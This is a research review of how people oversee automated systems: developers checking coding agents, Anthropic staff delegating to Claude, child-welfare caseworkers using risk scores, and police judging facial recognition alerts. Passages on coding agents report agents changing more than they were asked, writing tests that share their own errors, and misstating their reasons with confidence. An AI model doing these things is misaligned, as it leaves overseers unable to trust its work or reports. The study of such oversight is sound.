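Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers about how they oversee coding agents, which plan a programming task, edit files and run commands on their own. The interviews, held in July and August 2025, lasted about an hour each. Without defining oversight, the interviewer asked what developers did before, during and after the agent's work, how they stepped in, and what they inspected to decide whether the result was good. The questions were mostly about usual practice, whereas a critical decision interview reconstructs one incident. People can more easily make a general account sound neater than the work was.

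All 17 participants used agents at least once a week, and 13 had seven or more years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The researchers had not planned this, but developers at other firms hesitated to take part because of confidentiality agreements and competition over agents.

### Four forms of oversight

Some oversight happens before the agent has a task. Developers set limits in the agent's settings or in a file of standing instructions, for example by listing things it must never delete. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this a priori control. One developer revised the instruction file constantly, while another had hardly touched the default settings. Several felt they had little control over the agent whatever they did. One of them used an agent that another team had set up and did not think their own team could choose its AI model.

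Developers then draft a plan with the agent, question its choices and break the task into pieces small enough to test separately. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this co-planning. If the agent still misunderstands the task, some developers write the most important lines themselves. One developer had learned to do this after an agent left to work alone made a technical decision in one part of the project, lost track of it and made a conflicting one hours later, so the parts did not fit together. Planning takes effort too, because developers cannot always tell in advance how much detail an agent needs.

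Developers rarely watched the agent as it ran. Most never set out to read its reasoning, and the others mostly glanced at it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because the developers had already cut the work into small tasks. On commercial software, an agent typically finished such a task in a minute or less, so a developer could wait for the result. Watching also seems to have been of limited use. One developer estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and sounded confident anyway. Another found that correcting an agent midway rarely got it back on track, so they stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again. Instead of watching closely, some developers became suspicious when a run took unusually long.

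The developers talked most about reviewing the finished work. How closely they reviewed it depended on what the code was for. One approved every line individually because colleagues relied on this developer's exact knowledge of the code when making decisions. Another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations that nobody would build on. Reviewing was hard because the developers had not written the code. One spent a long time trying to change a font size. Developers also felt they had to reread everything after the agent fixed a problem, because it might have changed something else.

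Whether the first two forms count as oversight depends on the definition. Baum and Laux's definition fits the developer who kept revising the instruction file better than the one who kept the defaults. Dhanorkar and colleagues do not want to relabel ordinary good engineering as oversight, but they point out that some developers did this early work specifically to prevent failures they had seen before. They also acknowledge that their questions about before, during and after helped produce the four categories.

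The explanation for why developers rarely watched agents may no longer hold, because agents now work for much longer. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) had 19 experienced developers share their screens and think aloud for about 40 minutes while working with agents. These developers distinguished monitoring an agent from waiting for it. While waiting, some supervised other agents, and one did other work or watched YouTube. In online discussions the researchers also analysed, a developer described leaving agents to run for days.

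Yet *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. More developers may be watching than in 2025, or people may count an occasional glance as watching, and survey answers can't show which is true.

### Four shortcuts in reviewing

Developers could not review everything thoroughly, so they used shortcuts. At first, one researcher saw the shortcuts as risky and another saw them as a way of coping. After looking at why developers used them, the two agreed to describe them as "imperfect-yet-necessary". But a shortcut can be unsafe even when developers have a good reason to use it, and the interviews do not show how many errors developers missed by using each one.

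**Trusting the plan.** Several developers treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done. One read the plan and the result and did not care what happened in between. This works if the agent keeps to the plan and the plan leaves it few choices, but a plan written before the work cannot show where the agent departed from it. If the plan is to add a date field to a form, and the agent also changes how the database stores every other date, a developer who checks the plan will not see the second change. Such departures are common. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they had intervened because an agent changed more than they had asked for.

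**Trusting the tests.** Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code. Relying on tests is reasonable when they cover everything the software must do and somebody other than the agent has checked them. However, if an agent misunderstands a request and writes both the code and the tests, it can make the same mistake in both, and the tests will pass. Another developer gave the example of asking for a route from X to Y with a break at T. The agent might write code for exactly that trip, and a test of that trip would pass, even though the developer wanted a setting for the length of the stop. Tests may also miss security holes or code that is too tangled to maintain.

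Many developers skimmed the agent's output, explanations and summaries of changes. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but it is much less effective at finding errors in code that looks right. In the survey, 51% found it difficult to spot problems in such code. One interviewed developer compared each piece of work with the reason the agent gave for it. This catches work that does not match its explanation, but misses a mistake that appears in both. Another asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change. Such a diagram helps a reviewer navigate the change, but it may be wrong because the agent misread its own code.

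**Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground.** When developers did not know a programming language or library, they tended to accept what the agent did. This is tolerable if a mistake would do little harm and the developer can judge the software by running it. Otherwise it is the most dangerous of the four shortcuts, because developers rely most on the agent where they are least able to notice its errors. One developer released a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". An auditor would find that the review covered the whole change. A lack of time can have a similar effect. Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

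One interviewed developer gave the same task to two agents and trusted the result more if they agreed. Comparing their results helps catch errors that only one of them makes. Developers in the discussions studied by Park and colleagues likewise had models from different companies review each other's work, on the theory that their blind spots differ. Where models share a blind spot, they can agree on a wrong result.

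The shortcuts are riskier in combination. A developer who approves the agent's plan, sees its tests pass and skims its summary has made three checks, but all three rely on material the agent produced.

### Anthropic's engineers

In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers about their use of its AI system, Claude, and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to it. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all, and others to mean only a light check, so we can't conclude that they carefully reviewed the other 80% or more.

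In the interviews, engineers said they preferred to give Claude tasks that were easy to check, boring, or unimportant if they went wrong. Some used Claude mainly for subjects they knew little about, to save time, while others kept to familiar ones so that they could judge the result. In one security engineer's example of why familiarity helps, Claude proposed a clever but dangerous solution, and it took experience to see the danger.

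Such experience may be harder to gain when Claude does the work. An engineer who tracks down a fault by hand reads a lot of code unrelated to the fault and learns from it how the system fits together. If Claude goes straight to the fault, the engineer doesn't learn this. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision" because supervising Claude requires coding skills that relying on Claude may erode. One engineer worried more about losing the ability to use AI safely than about losing the ability to write code. Some engineers did tasks without Claude to stay in practice.

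Unlike Bainbridge's control-room operators, an engineer needs these skills even when nothing has obviously failed, to check whether anything has. But not everyone at Anthropic was worried. Some thought they learned faster with Claude, and one accepted that their skills were fading but expected to recover them if necessary. The interviews are good evidence that engineers disagree about the risk, but finding out whether their ability to catch errors has declined would require testing it.

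The job has also changed since those interviews. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and that staff were correcting Claude or taking over from it less often. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. In June, Fortune (2026) reported, based on an account by Boris Cherny, the creator of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, that a team of Claude instances does the review and a human still approves. An approver who relies entirely on that review is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense but provides little oversight.

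Members of the Claude Code team gave a more detailed account to the software developer Simon Willison in July. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) reports that the people responsible for the most critical code still review every change to it by hand, while Claude alone reviews some changes to the "outer layers" of the product. The team said this took more than six months, and that they removed human review from particular files once the automated reviewer seemed to catch all the problems in them. The change was deliberate, so it isn't drift, but anyone who relied on the statement that a human approves the code would be wrong about those files.

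### What interviews add to records

An approval record might show that a developer accepted a change after ten seconds. An interviewer can ask whether the developerLeft it unread or had already spent an hour agreeing on a plan that left little to check. Claude Code's usage records show that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often and also interrupt the agent more often, but not what they are thinking when they do either.

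Workarounds are also easy to misread. The developer who gave up on correcting agents midway would leave a series of cancelled runs, which might look like abandoned tasks or a faulty agent. An audit that counted only approvals and rejections would miss most of the effort that went into planning and setting limits. Some of this early work leaves traces, such as the instruction file, but an auditor who hadn't talked to a developer might not know to look for them.

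Interviews can also reveal gaps in overseers' knowledge that they would not mention on a review form. One developer admitted that they usually had to trust the model when working with an unfamiliar library.

### What people leave out

People forget routine actions, even recent ones. Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team told Willison that he no longer remembered pressing the buttons to allow an agent's actions, and remarked on how much "amnesia" there was about this. A colleague recalled reading every permission request extremely carefully in the early days. She may well have done so, but we can't confirm it from her memory.

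People's accounts of their work can be incomplete even minutes after they finish it. After the coding sessions, Park and colleagues asked each developer to draw a diagram of how they supervised the agent. The researchers then used their observations and the think-aloud recordings to fill in steps that the diagrams omitted.

Gradual changes may be harder still to notice. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two years of activity logs from 400 developers who used an AI assistant and 400 who did not, and separately surveyed 62 developers. Half of those surveyed thought AI had not changed how often they edited their code, and 53% saw no change in how often they switched between tasks. In the logs, monthly deletions rose by about 102 each month among AI users, compared with fewer than 8 among non-users. AI users also returned to their programming software from other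 windows increasingly often, while non-users did so less. These results are a good reason not to rely on self-reports to detect gradual changes. They don't prove that anyone misreported their own behaviour, because the survey and the logs covered different people and switching windows isn't quite the same as switching tasks.

General questions can also give too favourable a picture. Wu and colleagues asked separately about reviewing code and about approving an agent's actions, such as running commands or reading files that contain passwords. Of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. If an interviewer had asked only whether they were careful reviewers, they would have honestly said yes. Often approving some type of action without close review was more common among developers who knew of a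 security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who did not (43%). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Online surveys have the further problem that the respondent may not be a person. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. They removed most of the others for being incomplete, duplicated or suspiciously fast, and five for identifying themselves as bots or language models. One rejected answer began "A strong survey response would be". Video interviews make this kind of fraud harder, but are practical only for much smaller groups.

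People who agree to an interview are also unusual. Dhanorkar and colleagues began with their professional contacts and sought heavy users, while Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to have worse versions of the same difficulties. That is plausible for other developers, but the officers in the fictional benefit office could not break a claim into smaller tasks or tell the AI to start again, so they would probably take different shortcuts.

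Finally, answers can depend on who is asking. Anthropic's survey was not anonymous, and the company acknowledges that staff may have exaggerated the benefits of its product. Microsoft has a similar interest, since 15 of the 17 developers used GitHub Copilot, which it owns. Employees might overstate how much they delegate if their company is enthusiastic about AI, or how carefully they review if it worries about liability. An admission that could embarrass the speaker, such as not reading what the agent did, is therefore more credible than a claim to read every line. The interviewer can partly test that claim by opening a large change that the developer approved last week, picking a line and asking what it does.

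## Observation in child-protection and welfare offices

A worker on the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, told researchers that they had never changed a recommendation because of a computer-generated risk score. The researchers also watched the same worker handle a referral, which is a report that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. The worker was going to recommend no investigation, but saw a high score and recommended one, explaining "I have to recommend it". The county's rules did not require this, because the score was below the level that makes an investigation mandatory. The researchers would have missed the changed recommendation if they had only interviewed the worker (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*).

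### Watching, asking and recording

In shadowing, a researcher follows workers through their day and notes what they do. Kawakami and colleagues used contextual inquiry, in which the researcher also asks about the work as it happens. They watched nine call screeners, who answer the hotline, and two supervisors. The workers thought aloud while making decisions, and the researchers asked no questions during calls. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed these eleven people and two more supervisors.

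Observation is slow. In about 37.5 hours of visits and interviews, the researchers saw 21 decisions involving the tool. Screeners took 32 calls while the researchers watched, but only seven led to a recommendation that used the score. Supervisors made the other 14 decisions in an hour and a half. For all other decisions, the researchers relied on what workers told them.

Researchers can also sit in on meetings. People who decide as a group have to give some of their reasons aloud, so an observer can hear them without interrupting. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes a two-year ethnography, a study of a workplace from the inside, at a private agency that provides child welfare services for the state of Wisconsin. One researcher attended 80 meetings of 60 or 90 minutes. The researchers then interviewed 20 staff members and asked about frustrations that people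 had shown in the meetings.

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of meetings that Douglas County, Colorado, filmed for them. They analysed the transcripts twice, independently, and then resolved their disagreements, which is impossible when the only record of a meeting is one observer's notes. However, the county properly saved recordings of only 41 of the 52 meetings it filmed. The researchers also told speakers apart by details such as clothing, so they could not follow one caseworker from meeting to meeting.

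### The caseworker's written role

The two counties use similar tools. Each tool searches government records about a family and produces a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Staff then decide whether to send an investigator.

In Douglas County, a team of caseworkers reviews the family's history and the new referral and reaches an initial view before opening the score, which it is supposed to factor into the final decision. In a mandatory three-hour training session, caseworkers learned that the score does not reflect the new referral and does not oblige them to do anything. Forming a view first protects the team's own judgment. It also helps an observer, who can tell from a transcript whether the team changes its mind after seeing the score, because the team has already stated its view.

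In Allegheny County, a call screener researches the family, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Either may disagree with the score, but if the score is 18 or higher, an investigation is mandatory unless the supervisor overrides the score and explains why in writing. Below 18, the supervisor is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but at 18 or above the role is closer to a switch, because the investigation goes ahead unless the supervisor acts to prevent it.

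### Which scores the Douglas County teams used

The transcripts cover 207 referrals. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each, with a range from one minute to 40. On average, they spent three minutes going through the family's past, four and a half reading the new referral, and just under three on the initial discussion. That left less than two minutes for everything else, including the score if the team had one.

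Teams readily accepted scores that agreed with them, and Eiermann and colleagues did not see anyone question one. One caseworker said such a score "makes sense", and the team moved on to the next family. This is a weakness in the oversight, because if the team and the tool are wrong in the same direction, nobody rechecks the case.

Caseworkers had to make a yes-or-no decision, and they mostly ignored scores in the middle of the scale. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and an uncertain team found that an 8 didn't help. Yet the screen also showed the percentage of children the authorities removed at each score, which was under 5% for any score below 9, so the 8 was more informative than its place near the middle of the scale suggested. Caseworkers discussed only the scores, never these percentages.

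Very high and very low scores drew the most attention, especially when the team disagreed with them. Caseworkers then usually looked for a fault in the tool. They argued that it gave too much weight to a family's history or to particular risks such as alcohol, or that it lacked facts they knew, for example that a social worker was already helping the family. One team decided not to investigate a referral with a score of 19 because the problems were old and the agency had already looked into them.

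These objections had some basis, since the tool did ignore the new referral. But the caseworkers also expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, when the tool did not use criminal records. A team that can explain away any disagreement with the score will learn little from it when it is right.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the final decision, both towards investigating. In one, a team had decided not to investigate alleged physical abuse because crucial information was missing. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team had closed a referral about alleged sexual abuse because the child already had another referral open. After seeing a score of 20, the team contacted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed a single investigation.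 The rate of change was higher than two in 207, because only some of the teams had access to scores.

The researchers also found no significant association between scores and decisions, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. Its margin of error ranges from about 60% lower odds of an investigation to about 80% higher odds for a ten-point increase in score. The comparison of each team's view before and after it saw the score is better evidence that scores rarely changed minds.

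The paper came out in January 2026, but the county made the recordings soon after it introduced the tool. The county has since updated the tool, and its teams moved to virtual meetings during the COVID-19 pandemic. Eiermann and colleagues acknowledge that teams might respond differently now.

### Why Allegheny's workers followed the score or didn't

Allegheny County had used its tool for about five years when Kawakami and colleagues visited. They identified four things that affected how much workers relied on it.

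Workers judged the scores partly by what they knew about the case. A screener can ask the person making a report why they are calling. Several high scores seemed to come from repeated reports by separated parents trying to get each other into trouble. In another case, workers overrode the score because the tool had counted the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. They also investigated a family with a low score because a relative who worried them was visiting, which the tool could not take into account.

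Workers also relied on their beliefs about how the tool worked, and these were less reliable. The county publishes details of the tool on the web but deliberately tells its own staff little, for fear that they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. So the workers experimented by betting on what a score would be, or by running the tool again without a relative and comparing the results. They got a lot right, but one worker insisted that the allegations had no effect and then watched the score rise after new ones were added. Many also thought that every extra person on a referral raised the score, but more children lowered it. An overseer with a mistaken belief like these may correct for an error the tool hasn't made.

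Pressure from the organisation was a third influence. At monthly meetings, an analytics team discussed how often staff had overridden mandatory investigations. Workers did not know of any fixed limit but felt that they had exceeded one in some months. Some said they went along with scores against their own judgment, and one said that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Having to explain overrides in writing also deterred workers, as Sterz and colleagues would expect. The county wanted the explanations to make people reflect and to provide feedback on the tool. But workers found writing them tedious, and the replies tended to explain why the score had been right, so some stopped giving feedback.

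Supervisors also felt pressure to investigate fewer families. The caseworkers who carry out investigations sometimes complained about pointless ones, and one supervisor cited their workload when deciding not to investigate a family with a score of 13.

The fourth was a mismatch between the prediction and the decision. The tool estimates the risk of removal over two years, while workers mainly want to know whether a child is safe now. One worker pointed out that only the agency can remove a child, so its own involvement makes removal more likely. Others found the two-year estimate useful, particularly when undecided. One worker tended to follow the score when in a hurry, which is when workers are least likely to check a mistaken score properly.

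Workers believed they disagreed with the tool less often than they once had, partly because they had got used to it and partly because they no longer expected their objections to change anything. This would be drift, but visits spread over two weeks cannot confirm a change over five years. The evidence for it is therefore work-as-disclosed, meaning what workers say about their own work.

### Changing the answers instead of the result

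The Wisconsin agency works with children after an investigation has found abuse or neglect, and its tasks include finding them foster homes. *Child Welfare System* (2020), an early paper based on 25 observed meetings, reported that a placement algorithm recommended settings fairly well, but that staff often overrode it because of policy or legal requirements. The authorities had also reused the algorithm to set foster parents' pay, with unintended consequences. Saxena and Guha's later paper explains how such consequences arise.

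The algorithm uses an assessment called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths, or CANS. Every six months, caseworkers answer 104 items about a child, with information from the foster parents. The assessment was originally a way for professionals to share what they knew about a child's needs. The algorithm uses the answers to determine which mental health services the child should get, which of five levels of foster home the child needs, and how much to pay the foster parents. Unlike the hotline workers, these caseworkers supply most of the algorithm's input, so they can change a result by changing an answer.

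Caseworkers exaggerate children's needs for several reasons. Basic pay is low and good foster homes are scarce, so they inflate scores to help foster parents keep a child. Pay also falls when a child's behaviour improves, which penalises foster parents who do well. Some foster parents press for inflated scores because they expect the rate they received for an earlier child. In one case, staff knew that a child became severely ill every year around the holidays and that a foster parent had to give up work to care for the child. The assessment covered only the previous 30 days, so staff raised the scores in advance.

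Other changes had less to do with what the child needed. When the algorithm recommended a residential centre and the centres were full, staff altered the scores so that the child could go to a group or foster home, even one poorly equipped for the child's needs.

A program director at the agency thought staff were interpreting the algorithm as they interpret any other policy, to make it work for people, and did not consider any of this gaming. That is a reasonable defence of the holiday adjustment. But the practice as a whole also sent some children to therapy they didn't need and left the agency with data that no longer described the children in its care.

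An auditor who compared recommended placements with actual ones could miss all of this. If a caseworker changes the answers until the algorithm recommends the available home, the recommendation matches the placement and the records show no override. The 2020 paper described staff who openly overrode the algorithm, and the later one adds that they could also get the result they wanted without overriding it.

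The agency's staff did not object to algorithms in general. They were much more willing to use 7ei, a tool the agency had built around its own approach to childhood trauma. A team discusses and scores seven aspects of a case, such as the child's relationships, and supervisors track how the scores change. But the agency had also paid for training, expert supervision and special meetings, so the tool's design may not be the main reason for its success. 7ei also doesn't predict outcomes, so staff have much less to override.

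### Reluctance in Polish employment offices

Between 2014 and 2019, all public employment offices in Poland had to use a profiling algorithm to decide what help an unemployed person could get. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* explains that staff had previously based this decision on legal categories, such as long-term unemployment or single parenthood, and that critics thought this left staff too much discretion.

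Many staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to investigate why. They point to ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance, how local managers passed the policy on, and working conditions. Some staff worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. As in Wisconsin, a count of overrides would not include these workarounds.

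Officials had also given staff two duties that were hard to reconcile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes profiling as an attempt to standardise how staff selected people for help. An employee who often overrode the profiling would have brought back the variation it was meant to remove. Officials also kept the algorithm's rules secret, which would have made its results hard to check.

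*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) uses the Polish case to develop a framework for studying oversight by frontline staff. Earlier research mostly attributed over-reliance to cognitive limitations such as automation bias. The framework adds the policy, organisational, professional and technological conditions that affect what staff can do. It draws on research into human–computer interaction and into "street-level bureaucracy", the study of how frontline officials shape policy through everyday decisions.

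The framework would also suit Allegheny County. The mandatory investigation at 18 is a policy, the monthly meetings are organisational, and the workers' view that their job is to protect children from immediate danger comes from their profession. The screen that shows a score without reasons is a technological problem. Training workers to resist automation bias would not change any of these.

### How far the office explains the response

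| Office | How staff responded | Conditions that may explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Douglas County | Accepted scores that agreed with them, ignored middling ones, explained away most others | A new tool, an initial view before the score, no routine pushback from supervisors |
| Allegheny County | Followed some high scores against their own judgment, overrode others, ignored middling ones | Monthly discussion of overrides, written explanations, little training |
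| Wisconsin agency | Changed the answers behind the recommendation | Scarce foster homes, low pay, an obligation to use the result |
| Polish employment offices | Rarely objected openly, sometimes worked around the profile | Ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance, working conditions |

The table suggests that staff argue with a tool when doing so causes them little trouble, and otherwise defer to it or work around it. The Allegheny evidence supports this best, because workers there said they followed scores to avoid trouble.

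But the offices differ in too many ways to be sure. Douglas County's tool was new, whereas workers in Allegheny had had years to get used to theirs. The methods differed too. Kawakami and colleagues could ask workers about pressure in private, while a transcript shows pressure only if someone mentions it in front of colleagues and a camera. This happened once in Douglas County, when a team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision "because of the score", but there may have been more pressure that nobody mentioned.

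People in the same office also responded differently to the score. One Allegheny screener said "I decide whatever I think", while another found the score most helpful for close decisions. Working conditions can't fully explain this difference, because they worked under the same rules.

Some of the workers' behaviour probably comes from the tools. Workers in both counties disregarded middling scores, even though the counties had different procedures. A 20-point scale is an awkward basis for a yes-or-no decision, however the office is managed.

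Caseworkers in both counties often justified disagreeing with a score by pointing to details in the referral that the tool could not read. A newer AI system that reads the referral would remove much of the caseworkers' advantage over the tool. Eiermann and colleagues consider how such a system would affect them an open question.

### What an observer misses

The Douglas County teams knew they were being observed, and during one recorded meeting a caseworker remarked that the research was "why they're watching us". Eiermann and colleagues think self-censorship was unlikely, because the teams chatted freely about their personal interests. The chat is some evidence that the teams spoke candidly, but it gives less support to the finding that they closely followed the rule to consult the score, since people can easily follow a rule while they are being recorded.

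Much of the work also happens outside the meetings that researchers observe. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a computer analysis of case notes at a child welfare agency where researchers had already observed meetings and interviewed staff at length. The analysis found work that the earlier study had missed, such as helping families to manage medical consent. An observer at a meeting can see how the group discusses a case, but one member may have made up their mind while reading the file the day before. Volckmar-Eeg and Andresen (2025), who did extensive fieldwork in frontline welfare services, likewise write in *Detective Work and Invisible Assessments* that little is known about what happens between the input and the output of a caseworker's assessment.

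The main limit of observation is that it cannot show whether a decision was right. If a team decides not to investigate, the agency often has no contact with the family, which may never learn it was reported. The observer can judge whether the team's reasons were sensible, but a decision made for sensible reasons can still leave a child in danger.

### Whether the decisions were better

A randomised trial in another large Colorado county comes closer to answering this. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) followed 4,681 children reported to the county between November 2020 and March 2022. For about half the families, chosen at random, the teams could see a score similar to Douglas County's but did not have to use it. Grimon and Mills then compared the two groups' later hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families.

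Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. These teams investigated more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health, while the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. They did not simply investigate more of the families with high scores. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have done alone. This result is less certain because an algorithm could not legally or practically make the decisions by itself, so the researchers had to model what would have happened.

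The evidence that children were safer is promising but not conclusive. The improvement on an index of six kinds of hospital visit only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.046), and the researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance but not how to combine them. A similar trial in a different agency was too small to detect effects on children. The Colorado trial compared teams with and without a score, so it does not show how many of the tool's errors the teams caught.

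Even so, the trial gives reason not to judge oversight by how often people change their minds. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the score led them to talk more about matters it did not cover, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. A score could therefore improve a decision without anyone deferring to it, and counting only reversals would miss that effect.

The timing of the score may matter. In this county, the team saw it after hearing the new allegation and then discussed what to do, but the Douglas County teams had their main discussion before seeing it. Showing the score late protects the team's independence, but if the score helps by directing attention, the delay loses some of that benefit. Neither study compared the two orders.

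## Observation in police operations and hospitals

The child-welfare teams had several minutes to discuss each family. A police officer checking a live facial recognition match may have only seconds, because the person is walking away. Cameras film passers-by, and software compares their faces with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. It alerts an officer when a passer-by's face is similar enough to one on the list.

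London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of facial recognition between 2016 and 2019, all during real operations. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) covers the last six, in Stratford, Soho and Romford. Fussey, a sociologist, sat with the officers who judged the alerts, attended their briefings and talked to their colleagues on the street. A later paper, *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion* (Fussey, Davies and Innes), combines more than 50 hours of observation in London with 35 hours at similar trials in South Wales.

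### An officer judges each match

Under the written procedure, an officer in a control room, usually a van, compares the camera image with the watchlist photograph and decides, on the balance of probability, whether they show the same person. If so, the officer radios a description to colleagues on the street, who find the person and ask for proof of identity before deciding whether to make an arrest. British data protection law bars the police from taking a significant decision about someone by automated means alone, unless another law allows it. Every briefing Fussey attended included the instruction that an alert alone never confirms a match. On paper, the control-room officer is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because nobody gets stopped unless the officer accepts the match.

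At 14:22 on 17 December 2018, the system issued an alert in Leicester Square. The officer judging it tried to radio a description, but neither the radio nor the street team's tablets worked. The officer leaned out of the van and tried again, then ran after the person, who had almost crossed the square, and stopped them. It was the wrong person. The watchlist photograph showed moles that were missing from the camera image, and the eyes were a different colour. The officer could have seen both differences in the van, but the equipment failures left no time to look.

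The six trials produced 46 alerts. Fussey and Murray excluded three that came before a street team was ready and one that repeated an earlier match. Officers rejected 16 of the remaining 42 and tried to stop the person in the other 26 cases. They lost four people in the crowd and stopped 22. Identity checks showed that the match was wrong for 14 of the 22 and correct for the other eight.

Nobody checked the identities of the people whose matches officers rejected, so some of those rejections may have been mistakes. Officers detected at most 53% of the false matches (16 of 30). The rate would be that high only if all 16 rejections were correct and the four people who disappeared were really on the watchlist.

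Even a correct match could be a poor reason to stop someone. The courts had already dealt with one of the eight people, who was no longer wanted. An officer cannot tell from comparing two faces that the watchlist is out of date.

Thompson (2019) reports in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that the force chose not to comment on a draft of the report but attacked the findings after publication. The counts are fairly reliable, because Fussey and Murray had agreed them with the force's own evaluators.

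### Ready to act before the check

Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene" among officers, which began to form before any alert arrived. Two of the briefings that told officers to use their judgment also praised the system's accuracy, and at one of them an officer called it "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Officers first rejected a match midway through the third trial, after they had acted on seven matches, six of which were wrong.

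The watchlist also made people look suspicious, because the police had an interest in everyone on it. Some officers considered the alleged offence when judging a match, although it has no bearing on whether two faces are the same. South Wales Police told operators in training to ignore the software's similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1. Operators often read high scores aloud anyway, and in London a high score tipped several decisions towards a stop. The highest-scoring matches in the London trials were correct, so operators had some reason to notice the score, but an officer who relies on it is no longer giving an independent opinion.

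Boredom may have contributed. The second Stratford trial produced one alert in ten hours, and officers wrongly acted on it. Fussey and colleagues suggest that officers are more inclined to act on a rare alert because it relieves the boredom. This is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing how officers respond to many alerts after quiet and busy periods.

After an alert, officers often started to act while colleagues were still deciding. In Stratford, the street team stood so close to the cameras that a matched person reached them within seconds. Standing further away would have given the control room more time but made it easier to lose the person. Control-room officers sometimes sent out a description before they had decided, so that the street team could keep the person in sight. This was a sensible precaution, but every time they did it, officers went on to attempt a stop,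 even when the control room concluded that the match was wrong. In practice, stops no longer waited for the control room's approval and went ahead unless somebody called them off. In Romford, officers adopted a policy of stopping the person if those in the van disagreed.

The Romford street teams also had handheld devices that received each alert at the same time as the control room, along with possible matches too weak to trigger an alert. The force intended the devices partly as a second check. But street officers never used them to reject a match that the control room had accepted, and frequently used them to overrule a rejection, so the second check could only add stops. In the last trial, street officers made the decisive choice at least five times and were right twice. One of the people they wrongly stopped was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plain-clothes officers surrounded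 him and led him by the wrists into a side street, and the control room later judged the match not credible. Senior officers told the researchers that police culture made it difficult to tell street officers how to act.

Officers who acted in haste were sometimes right. The control room had rejected one of the two matches that the street officers got right. In Soho, officers in the van were deciding that a match was wrong because of an apparent age difference when a colleague who had already left caught the right person. But that was the only confirmed match among nine alerts that day, so pursuing every alert would have led to many mistaken stops.

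Officers in South Wales did not always defer to the system. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, operators judged only 78 of its 2,632 alerts credible. Many of the alerts occurred because the watchlist photographs were poor. The false matches bored and frustrated the operators, and one whose van had produced few correct alerts came to trust the system less. If officers learn scepticism from seeing the system fail, they will have fewer chances to learn it as the system improves.

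### What had changed by 2026

The London trials used a similarity threshold of 0.55, as the supplier recommended. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the force now uses at least 0.6 and typically 0.64. Fussey and Murray published the scores for the 37 eligible alerts in Soho and Romford. Only three reached 0.64, and all were correct. A threshold of 0.64 would have removed every known false match in those four trials, along with five of the eight correct ones. Scores from a newer version of the software might not be comparable, but the calculation shows how a higher threshold can remove almost all false alerts even if officers judge them no better.

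False alerts have become rare. The force says that more than three million faces passed its cameras in one year, with 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* reports 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the system wrongly flagged ten people in the same period, eight of them black, and that officers did not stop four of the ten.

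This is much better for the public than the 14 mistaken stops in six trials, but it is less informative about the officers. An identity check normally clears an innocent person before any arrest, so the absence of wrongful arrests does not show that the control room is catching false matches. If officers stopped the other six people, the control-room check prevented at most four mistaken stops out of ten. That rate is no better than in the trials, though ten cases are too few for a proper comparison.

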